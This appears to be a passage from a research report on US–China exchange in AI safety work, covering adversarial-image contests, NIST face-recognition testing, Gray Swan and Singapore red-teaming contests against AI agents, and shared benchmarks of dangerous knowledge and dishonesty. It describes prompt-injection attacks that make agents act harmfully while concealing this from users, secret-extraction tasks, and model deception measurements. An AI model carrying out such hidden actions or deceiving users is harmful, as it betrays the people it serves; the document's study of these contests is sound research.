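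Citations show even less about trust. Anyone who doubted the Tsinghua team could test the two-line rule on a few hundred images, so an American could adopt it without trusting the team. Published methods are therefore well suited to a low-trust channel, but even thousands of citations would not show that either side would tell the other about an accident.

The published equations were enough for a competent programmer to rebuild the attack, and the code and descriptions also gave the number of steps and the exact weight of each practice classifier. In the joint contest report, the teams also described some of their failures, which researchers often share only in conversation. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, found that randomly rotating and stretching images made non-targeted attacks more reliable but severely weakened targeted ones.

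The joint report is the clearest record of contact. Its 23 authors include the three Google Brain organisers, all six members of the Tsinghua team, and entrants from American universities and companies, so they at least agreed to put their names to the same account. But each team's methods have a separate section, and Kurakin and colleagues do not describe any meetings or how they worked together. They could have written the report by emailing their sections to an editor. If the contest led to visits, job offers or lasting friendships, the evidence would be in travel records and people's memories rather than in citations.

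The two sides were also harder to tell apart in 2017. The second-placed defence, which randomly resized and padded each image to disrupt the alterations, came from a team with members at Johns Hopkins University, Snap and the American research arm of Baidu, a Chinese company. One of Dong's co-authors worked at Intel's laboratory in China. The contest is therefore better evidence of how methods move through a connected field than of how they would move between two closed ones.

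### Face-recognition tests under sanctions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a different kind of contest, which has continued through years of sanctions. Developers submit face-recognition software, and NIST tests how often it makes mistakes. In the 1:1 track, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In the 1:N track, it searches for one face among many.

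Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), companies, research institutes and universities may enter the test, but not anonymously. They encrypt their software and send it in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. NIST runs it on its own hardware and publishes the results under the developer's name. It promises to use the software only for the test and not to share it without permission. Entrants give up the right to bring claims against the US government over the test, so a Chinese company that enters has agreed not to bring a claim if NIST breaks that promise.

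Other entrants see only an entry's scores, though these can be quite detailed. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by a Lithuanian developer that takes part, NIST's table for 1:1 face recognition listed 451 developers in October 2026, with results for six kinds of comparison. One kind compares visa photographs with pictures taken at the border. With software set to wrongly match only one pair of strangers in a million, the best entry in that comparison misses 0.14% of genuine matches, and the median developer's misses 0.78%.

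A number like that helps a competitor even though it doesn't reveal the method. In an interview about NIST's tests published by AFCEA, an American association for defence electronics, the speaker said that a rival's much better result shows a developer that better performance is possible and may lead it to rethink its approach. NIST makes it hard to extract more than that. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page updated in April 2025, developers may submit to the main tracks only once every four months, which is far too seldom to recover a hidden test set by trial and error.

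Chinese companies did very well in these tests before the sanctions. In 2019, the Shanghai company Yitu had the most accurate software in the 1:1 track, and 19 of about 60 entrants whose origin *Wired* could determine were Russian or Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. A Yitu scientist told *Wired* that customers in China and abroad asked about its NIST results, so the American agency's scores were helping the company sell its products.

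In October 2019, the US government put Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and others on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, because of their alleged part in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, as Biometric Update's *U.S. drops Entity List hammer on Chinese facial recognition unicorns* reported. It added CloudWalk in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese government and biometrics suppliers respond to U.S. Entity List expansion*. The listings made the companies' participation in NIST's tests awkward, but they restrict what the companies can buy from American suppliers, and in the tests the companies provide technology to an American agency.

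NIST did not erase sanctioned companies' results from its rankings. Megvii was still tied for first place in the 1:1 track in March 2024, more than four years after its listing, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* still listed CloudWalk's software among the most accurate in March 2026. But software can stay in the rankings long after its developer submitted it, so it is less clear whether these companies still submit new software.

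A draft bill by Senator Brian Schatz would have barred Chinese and Russian companies from NIST's face recognition tests, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT* (2019). In July 2025, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged the FBI to stop certifying biometric devices from Chinese military-linked and surveillance companies. The FBI's programme, which certified the products of 32 Chinese companies at the time, is separate from NIST's, but both face the objection that official American approval can help a company sell surveillance equipment. This kind of exchange can therefore do harm even when no technology leaks, because it can improve an entrant's reputation. An AI safety contest would give a surveillance company less commercial advantage, though a good score could still help a developer look responsible.

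A developer can score highly and still be little known. In September 2026 a newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to the top of the 1:N results, and Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, could describe it only as a "mystery American developer". NIST has since made entry harder, but the new requirement concerns competence rather than identity. Newcomers to the 1:N track must now meet a minimum accuracy standard in 1:1 tests, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

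### Revealing entries during a contest or afterwards

NIST's entrants never see each other's software, while the 2017 teams could study each other's code after the contest. An organiser could also reveal entries during a contest. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested how this affects effort and reuse.

A contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, recruited 733 people from 69 countries, with 16% from the United States and 9% from China. Harvard Medical School supplied a real problem. Entrants had to write a program that identifies the gene segments in each of 100,000 genetic sequences as accurately and quickly as possible. The platform scored each submission automatically.

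Boudreau and Lakhani sorted the entrants by skill and assigned them at random to three groups, so that each had a similar mix of strong and weak programmers. Each group worked for two weeks. In the first group, everyone could see the scores, but nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the second group, everyone could see each submission immediately. The third group kept its code secret for a week and then shared it.

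All three groups competed for the same total prize money, $1,000 a week. In the group that shared throughout, half the money went to the five best programs and half to the people whose earlier code those programs used. The winners reported whose code they had used, and their answers did not affect their own prizes.

| | Code revealed at the end | Code revealed after one week | Code revealed throughout |
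|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing code throughout the contest reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did submitted about three programs each, compared with seven in the group that kept its code secret. They also reported working fewer hours, 10 instead of 14, although only 60% answered that question.

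Yet the sharing group produced by far the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, opening an average of 34 submissions each. They soon converged on the approaches that scored well and refined them together. Keeping code secret led people to explore more widely, but much of that exploration went into approaches that could never have won.

Each condition had only one group, so part of the difference may be luck. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better result under sharing may not hold for other problems, and regard the trade-off between effort and reuse as the general finding. Early sharing is riskier when the first promising idea is a dead end, because everyone may follow it.

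The experiment did not compare reuse within countries with reuse between them, so it cannot show whether Americans borrowed from Chinese entrants as readily as from each other. The participants also had little reason to fear one another. A team that expects a rival government to copy its work would probably hold back more than these participants did, or save its best idea for the last hour.

In a contest between attackers and defenders, early disclosure also makes the defenders' task harder. When the baseline defence became public after the first round in 2017, attackers could study its parameters instead of guessing them. This made the test harsher, but also more realistic if real attackers could obtain the same information. An organiser could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and disclosure by keeping entries secret until the deadline, publishing them, and then holding the contest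 again. The 2017 and 2018 competitions did roughly this.

Deciding when to publish entries has become more delicate as safety contests have moved from image classifiers to language models. An entry in 2017 was a program that took skill to adapt, whereas an attack on a language model is often a paragraph of text. Anyone who sees it can copy it and try it on a product that millions of people use, so organisers have more reason to wait for a fix before publishing.

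## Contests to break language models, 2024–2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University computer scientists, has run the largest public contests of this newer kind. It publishes few of the winning attacks. In its first contest, which opened in September 2024, 631 participants made about 100,000 attempts to get harmful content out of 25 models, according to Gray Swan (2024). Two later contests tested AI agents, which are models that can also take actions such as sending email or buying goods. British and American government institutes were involved in both.

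### The 2025 contest and its benchmark

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. The organisers set 44 target behaviours in simulated workplaces. One agent acted as a medical clerk that could look up the records of 100 patients but was instructed to discuss only the current user's. Entrants scored by getting it to reveal someone else's. Another agent sold insulin, and entrants had to make it charge ten times the legal price.

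Entrants had black-box access through a web page. Each model had a codename, such as Polaris or Orion, so entrants didn't know whose it was. Developers had not yet released some of the models. An automated judge ruled on each claimed success. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body and the main sponsor, reviewed appeals.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Entrants broke every model at least once on every behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) reported success rates ranging from 1.47% against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

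Even the lowest of these rates adds up over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.47% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77,

or 77%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some are much better at this than others.

Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), from the successful attacks. They filtered these with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, 4,700 in all. They ran the attacks on 19 models. One attempt per behaviour succeeded for between 20% and 60% of behaviours, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. The organisers planned a private leaderboard, refreshed through later contests, to stop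 developers from training on the attacks and outsiders from misusing them.

The public got the rankings, the paper and sample tasks, while the co-sponsoring companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got the full set of attacks, including those on each other's models. All 22 models came from developers in the United States, Britain, Canada and France, and Gray Swan named no Chinese company among the sponsors.

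### A second contest, with Chinese models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest on planted instructions, the same weakness the email assistant had. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to its user. A program checked the action, and in most scenarios a language model graded the reply.

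This time three of the 13 models were Chinese: DeepSeek V3.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The other ten were American. In three weeks, 464 participants held 271,588 chats with the models and recorded 8,648 successful attacks, a rate of 3.2%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The rate for Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Gemini and DeepSeek were the only models that were broken at least once in every scenario they were tested on. Robustness therefore didn't depend consistently on a model's country of origin, although the open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were generally easier to break than the Claude and GPT models.

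The comparison is reasonably fair to the Chinese models in that the organisers gave the models different codenames for each participant, so nobody could deliberately single out DeepSeek. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers also had some companies switch off their usual protective filters, so the scores measure the models alone rather than the products people use.

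In a later experiment that matters more for sharing, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models too. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they often worked on other weak models.

An attack that works on a strong American model is likely to work on Chinese models too, while the reverse is less often true. A Chinese developer who wanted to fix its models would learn most from the attacks on Claude, which are also the ones Anthropic has most reason to keep from anyone who might use them.

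### Who received the attacks

The organisers divided the results of the second contest as follows:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| AI companies that were partners in the contest | All attacks on their own models and on the open-weight models |
| The British and American government institutes | All the data |
| The public | The test environment without the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Qwen |
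| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

The paper lists no Chinese company among its authors or contributors. On the published record, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba received only what the public did, while American companies received the attacks on the Chinese models. The inclusion of these models does not show that their developers cooperated, because the models' parameters are public and Gray Swan could test them without asking.

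OpenAI did not receive the attacks on Claude either, so not all of the arrangement was aimed at China. The rule was tighter than in 2025, when sponsors received everything. American competitors apparently had some of the same worries about one another that governments have about their rivals.

The 95 public attacks are about 3.5% of the benchmark. Gray Swan chose attacks that had failed against every closed model in the contest, so publishing them posed no obvious risk to those products. They may still work against Qwen and other open-weight models. The added danger is probably small, because anyone can already download Qwen and look for attacks. Alibaba can also use the 95 as a test, but they are a small part of the contest's findings about Chinese models.

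The US government did more in the second contest than in the first. On 2 April, four days before the first contest closed, Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute as co-judge, but it credited the British with all the manual reviews of appeals. By the second contest, the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Three CAISI staff co-wrote the paper, and CAISI commented on the scenarios and scoring. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that it helped with the method of analysis and will use the data, including the participants' attack strategies, to improve its own security tests.

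CAISI has used such tests on Chinese models, and in the same article it cites its finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. A researcher in Beijing who entered the contest might therefore help an American agency show that Chinese products are unsafe. The finding may well be correct, and DeepSeek's users would benefit from knowing it, but the researcher's employer could still object.

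### Did Chinese researchers take part?

The general rules that Gray Swan had posted by June 2025 barred participants from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, but not from China. A Chinese entrant in the 2025 contest could therefore have spent a month prompting unreleased American models, though without knowing which ones they were.

It is unknown how many Chinese researchers entered these two contests. Gray Swan described the participants as global but did not report their nationalities, and the two papers don't give them either. The leaders of the 2025 contest are ranked under names such as zardav and Strigiformes, which don't reveal nationality. The public evidence shows that Chinese models were tested, but not that Chinese researchers took part.

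The pseudonyms also limit how much a good result can help someone's reputation. Five people tied on 924 successes in 2025, which is clear proof of skill, but a reader of the ranking cannot tell who they are or where they work. The top ten won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, so a high score can lead to personal contact. This would probably be difficult for a Chinese citizen applying to the institute, which is a British government body.

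Other rules might discourage Chinese entrants. Entrants give Gray Swan and its partners a permanent licence to use and share their submissions for any purpose, and the Chinese authorities had objected to something similar at Pwn2Own. Entrants also may not discuss their attacks with one another until Gray Swan has awarded the prizes, so strangers have little chance to work together during the contest.

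Sometimes the obstacle is paying prizes across borders. The organisers of LLM-PC, a contest on privacy attacks against language models, warned that they could not send prize money to China, India or several other countries because of US or local rules. Winners in those countries could still receive certificates.

American public contests have also excluded people living abroad when the subject was harmless. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise for NIST in autumn 2024 in which 457 people tried to make AI systems give bad advice about food, invent travel plans or reveal the endings of films. Only US residents could enter. This seems to have been because NIST is a national institution with a limited jurisdiction, rather than because the material was dangerous.

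In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a redesigned platform and a contest with $300,000 in prizes, which leading AI companies helped to fund, according to its *Latest News*.

### Singapore's first challenge, 2024

A host outside both countries can secure Chinese participation by inviting a Chinese team. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, did this for a contest in November 2024, which it organised with Humane Intelligence, the American nonprofit that had also run the residents-only exercise for NIST. The contest brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore, most of them specialists in language, culture or society rather than AI. The Chinese partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute.

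The contest's subject was bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) explains that the experts first attended two online workshops, where they collected examples of prejudice from their own countries and voted on which mattered most. The Chinese participants ranked national identity first, citing Western ideas about Chinese food and manners, and then stereotypes about regions of China and about gender. They were thus helping to write a test for American models, which comes close to meeting Cai Cuihong's objection to American-defined frameworks.

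The in-person contest lasted half a day. Participants tested the models Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya (from the Canadian company Cohere) and SEA-LION (from Singapore). IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would and not to try hacking. In one Mandarin exchange, a participant asked whether to promote healthy eating in Harbin or Jinan and pressed the model to choose. It chose Jinan, partly because the city's economy was probably stronger, and the participant reported this as regional bias.

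Each team tested three of the four codenamed models. Llama did not officially support Mandarin, so the Chinese team probably tested the other three, including Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. The team would have had a few hours of black-box access to test a frontier model on a subject much less sensitive than weapons or cyberattacks.

Participants reported 2,209 biased answers, and the judges accepted 1,335. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted cases, although IMDA warns that this partly reflects how well the participants spoke each language. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round. Mandarin was one of the languages, but that does not show that anyone entered from China, since many Singaporeans speak it.

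The scoring would not satisfy a suspicious rival. IMDA's staff judged the English answers, but each country had its own judge for answers in its language. The share of reports that judges accepted varied greatly between countries. Whether an answer is offensive or merely accurate is often a matter of opinion. The teams also asked the models different questions, so it is unsafe to rank the teams or the models by these figures.

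IMDA wanted a common testing method more than a ranking, so that testers in different countries could "rely on each other's results". The four stages are to define the risk, design the challenge, train people to judge the answers, and analyse the results. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) offers this method as a reference for other regions. As with the momentum method, readers who distrust the published results can repeat the exercise themselves.

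American companies provided models and support, and IMDA thanked Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The companies could learn from people in Beijing how their products handled Chinese stereotypes, about which their own staff might have missed a lot.

### Singapore's second challenge, 2026

The second challenge, on 19–21 January 2026, brought more than 80 people from 14 countries to Singapore. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) names five Chinese participants. Each partner organisation nominated its country's team, and the Chinese partner was Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Participation was by invitation, so the challenge was less open than Gray Swan's contests.

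The new challenge moved from bias to data leakage. An organiser told GovInsider that it focused on applications because that is where citizens have most contact with AI (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026). Participants had three hours to get secrets out of seven simulated applications, first in English and then in their own languages.

The new scoring removed most disputes over judging. Each application held a secret string of characters, different for every participant, and participants scored by submitting the right string. The first person to solve a task earned the most points. Participants from China did not have to trust a foreign judge or persuade one that an answer was harmful, but they still had to trust IMDA to keep the strings secret.

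Access to models was more limited than in 2024. The applications ran on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma and a version of SEA-LION that AI Singapore had built on Gemma. Google supported the event as a developer, but it gave the Chinese team access only to models that could already be downloaded in China.

Every participant solved at least one task in each language, but only six solved all the tasks. IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories. In three, attacks succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, with the widest gap at 52.5% against 21.6%. In the fourth, they succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26.3% against 37.6%. Approaches also did not carry over well between languages. Vietnamese participants solved the easy tasks within half an hour, then tried the same approach on applications in other languages, such as Malay, with less success. Developers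 who want to know how their models fail in Chinese therefore need testers who speak it.

IMDA published much more than Gray Swan did. Its report includes several successful attacks with the models' replies, and outlines how to solve all seven tasks. Publishing these details carried little risk because the applications were simulations and their secrets had no value. Even so, data leakage is closer than bias to cybersecurity. Some of the harder tasks depended on badly configured servers, which real hackers also look for.

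A Singaporean host is not automatically neutral. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, for example, planned to use the findings from a separate contest, the *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1*, in its own technology. The government office that would develop the winners' proposals serves national security agencies as well as companies. The agency listed the winners by team name, such as DeepAttack, which doesn't show their nationality. IMDA's choice of subjects probably reassured its guests as much as its location did.

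IMDA's two challenges brought Chinese researchers together with foreign colleagues, some of them from government bodies. In 2024 the Japanese group included people from Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). In 2026 the French and South Korean institutes sent observers (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). The rules forbade participants to collaborate during the contest, but they could talk at a training session, workshops and a discussion of the results.

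But neither challenge had an American team, and no American agency appears on the list of observers. The Americans involved were mainly the nonprofit's staff in 2024 and the companies that supplied models. Chinese experts examined American technology in Singapore without competing alongside or against American researchers.

People also need to meet more than once to form lasting ties. According to IMDA's participant lists, four of the five Indonesians in 2026 had taken part in 2024, but none of the Chinese participants had, and their partner institute had changed. Several other countries also sent entirely new teams, perhaps because the second challenge required different skills.

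## Shared benchmarks and joint papers: the publication record

Researchers may use the same benchmarks without ever entering the same competition. Anyone who downloads a benchmark can run it without registering, travelling or meeting a deadline, and its creators may never know. Chinese laboratories now use several Western benchmarks to measure the most serious risks of AI, including its possible use in building weapons.

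### Western tests in Shanghai

The best-documented case is Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, tested 18 models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, deceiving people and copying themselves onto other machines. Nine of the models were American, eight Chinese and one French. The laboratory wrote some of the tests itself and borrowed others, including these:

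- WMDP: multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The biology part has 1,273 questions.
- BioLP-bench: 800 test cases in which a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail.
- LAB-Bench: more than 2,400 questions on practical biology.
- Cybench: 40 professional-level tasks from hacking competitions. It turns contest material into a benchmark, as Gray Swan's ART does.
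- MASK: a test of honesty that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

The laboratory ran the biology tests with Inspect, the free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. The laboratory queried the closed models through their developers' official interfaces, so it needed no special cooperation from OpenAI or Anthropic.

It then sorted the results by two thresholds. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or released. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, none did for cyberattacks, and the laboratory could not rule out a crossing for biological and chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2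 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and still used Cybench. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Chinese proposals for safety policy also use the borrowed tests. The voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote for Chinese developers prescribes WMDP's biology questions and LAB-Bench for measuring biological risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

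By contrast, examples of American or European developers using Chinese tests of catastrophic risk are hard to find, although Chinese institutions have built such tests. Shanghai AI Lab's PACEbench tests whether AI agents can break into computer networks, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk tests from Beijing. The Chinese tests are newer, and some of PACEbench's targets run on a Chinese online training platform, which may make it harder for foreigners to repeat the experiment. A laboratory that relies on foreign tests also adopts someone else's definition of danger. Cai Cuihong makes a similar complaint about American-defined frameworks, but in this case the Chinese laboratory chose the tests itself.

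### What a shared test gives both sides

A shared test lets each side measure the other's models on the same scale as its own. On BioLP-bench, human experts find 38.4% of the mistakes. In the Shanghai report, OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%, while the best Chinese model found 21.6%. But on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about fixing failed experiments, DeepSeek-R1 came first with 76.9%, just below the experts' 79%. An American official who saw only the BioLP-bench result might wrongly conclude that Chinese models were far behind in this kind of biology.

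Outsiders can also check the numbers. The Shanghai report states that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on Cybench, but the scores it cites are 25% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and 7.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The two scores were probably swapped. Both models are open-weight and Cybench is public, so American researchers can run the 40 tasks to find out, without the Shanghai team's help.

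Shared benchmarks also give the two countries a common vocabulary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to release a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK is below 50%. The same developer's framework describes WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench. Shanghai AI Lab proposes an early warning when a model's safety score on Cybench falls below 0.6, which seems to mean that the model solves more than 40% of the tasks. Officials from the two countries could debate whether these limits are too lenient without first agreeing on what counts as a lie or a cyberattack.

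### How shared tests mislead

Benchmark scores are comparable only if both sides run the test the same way. Four of the six parts of LAB-Bench that Shanghai AI Lab used require tools, such as a way to search the scientific literature, but the laboratory tested the models without tools and warns readers to treat those results with caution. A laboratory that gave the same model a search engine would probably get a higher score, and someone comparing the two reports could mistake the difference for progress.

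The human scores are sometimes flimsy too. The expert baseline for WMDP's biology questions, 60.5%, comes from only two people, who had up to a week to answer without consulting outside sources.

Developers can also spoil a public test by training on it. A high score on WMDP is a sign of danger, so a dishonest developer would train its model to get those particular questions wrong without removing the underlying knowledge. A contest organiser can prevent this with a hidden test set, but if the questions are about weapons, one government would have to let the other, or a third party, hold material that it considers dangerous. WMDP was published without the most sensitive information, which avoided this problem but made the test only a rough proxy for the knowledge that matters most.

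Language is another source of error. Attackers in Singapore's second challenge often did better in regional languages than in English, so a model that looks safe on an English test may be less safe in Chinese. Shanghai AI Lab also used two tests of computer knowledge with questions in English and Chinese, SecBench and OpsEval. SecBench collected some of its 44,823 multiple-choice questions through a question-writing contest. GPT-4o had the highest score on OpsEval, 90.8%, but the second lowest on SecBench, 81.4%. A single overall score for each test cannot show whether the Chinese questions contributed to this difference.

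The two countries also disagree about what safety includes. Zhang and colleagues explain that China's 2023 rules require providers of many public AI services to show that their models uphold "core socialist values". A 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, fair commerce, individual rights and reliability. American developers would recognise some of these but would be unlikely to want to compete on content. However, China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, the dangers that WMDP and Cybench address. The two countries therefore disagree mostly about which other risks count as safety issues, which is less of an obstacle to shared tests of catastrophic risk than to shared tests of what a model may say.

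Two tests of dishonesty can rank the same models differently. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, scores models on both MASK and DeceptionBench, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.2% on MASK and DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.3%, but on DeceptionBench DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.7% and Claude 78.3%. The US and Chinese sides could therefore each truthfully cite a test that rated their own model as more honest.

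### Two ways of counting joint papers

Researchers can run another country's test without contacting the people who wrote it, but writing a paper together requires contact, at least by email. Co-authorship is the most common measure of scientific ties between countries. Two recent findings about American and Chinese researchers appear to contradict each other.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found that the United States and China had been moving apart since the 2000s. They collected nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and recorded which countries' institutions appeared on each. A raw count of joint papers mostly reflects the countries' size. In 2021, Italians wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues and Tunisians wrote 52, but these made up 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's, so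 France was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

To allow for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks, each country had on average the same number of international papers and the same number of partner countries as in reality, but chance decided who worked with whom. They then calculated

z = (w − E) / σ

where w is the actual number of joint papers between two countries, E is the average number in the random networks, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies from one random network to another. A negative z means that two countries work together less than their size would suggest.

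A hypothetical example shows how z can fall while cooperation grows. Suppose the random networks for one year contain an average of 100 US–China papers, with a standard deviation of 100, and the real number is 90, so z is −0.1. Some years later, both countries publish far more, the average and standard deviation are both 1,000, and the real number is 600. Joint papers have increased more than sixfold, but z has fallen to −0.4.

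Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together since 2008 than those in any other pair of countries, and the number kept rising. But the number expected from random networks was higher and rose faster. The same was true of citations between the two countries. Two other methods of constructing the random networks gave similar results.

Bucknall and colleagues looked only at AI safety papers and ranked foreign countries by how often their researchers were co-authors with Americans. China overtook Britain for first place in 2017 and held it through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author.

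Both findings can be true, because China can be the largest foreign partner and still be a smaller one than its output would predict. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* figures, researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to 6,772 English-language safety papers between 2019 and 2024, and those at British institutions to 2,471. With 2.7 times as many papers, China could overtake Britain even if an individual Chinese researcher were less likely than a British one to work with an American. The two findings also cover different subjects, so safety researchers may not have followed the general trend, but a ranking can't show whether they did.

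Neither finding shows the effect of recent politics. The gap Gallo and colleagues describe opened long before the current disputes, and part of it may reflect distance, language and a growing number of potential partners elsewhere. Their count of joint papers ends in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips in 2022.

### What an affiliation does not reveal

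Both counts rely on the institutions that authors list on their papers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the data that Bucknall and colleagues used counts a paper once for every pair of countries among its authors' institutions. For example, the six authors on Zhang and colleagues' article on Chinese safety policy list Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities in China, Williams College in the United States, and Oxford and a fellowship programme in Britain. The article would therefore count once each as a US–China, US–British and Chinese–British paper, although only one author lists an American institution. James Zhang lists both Tsinghua and the British fellowship, so even a paper he wrote alone could count as a "joint" Chinese–British paper.

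Affiliation also differs from nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a former classmate at Tsinghua counts toward the US–China total, but it would not if both worked at Stanford. Company laboratories are harder to classify. Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in China in 1998, belongs to an American company but has employed many Chinese scientists. Its papers with Chinese universities could count as domestic or international, depending on which country the database assigns to the laboratory.

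The sources are mainly in English and miss many Chinese-language papers. The Observatory also warns of errors in matching papers to countries and leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year. Its safety category must be broad, since it includes 11,829 papers from American institutions alone. The totals might not visibly change if a small group of researchers started or stopped working together on, say, preventing AI from escaping human control.

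### What large joint texts carry

Some joint texts have dozens of authors and are meant to settle what a field knows or should study next. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Britain led the interim version of May 2024, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as a collaboration between 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and the United Nations. The report had the backing of 33 governments by 2025. Such a review gives officials in both countries the same summary of the evidence, but it contains little that isn't already in the published literature. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments may put political pressure on such reviews to advance their own interests.

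The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* built on that report and turned from what is known to what researchers should study. Its planning committee wrote a draft and sent it to everyone attending the conference in Singapore, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, keeping the points on which most people agreed. They agreed on three broad areas of research:

- risk assessment, including better measurements, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without stealing it;
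- development, meaning how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result;
- control, meaning how to monitor systems after release and intervene when something goes wrong.

The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab. Several came from government safety institutes, such as those of Britain, Japan and South Korea. But the list includes nobody from a US federal agency or from a leading Chinese AI company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. The contributors did not sign a commitment to do any of the research.

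Singapore held a second conference in May 2026, and Chinese companies were better represented this time. People from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed to the updated text, along with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The text added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, safeguards for open-weight models, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. It also calls for better threat models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, though rivals can agree that these are needed much more easily than they can exchange them.

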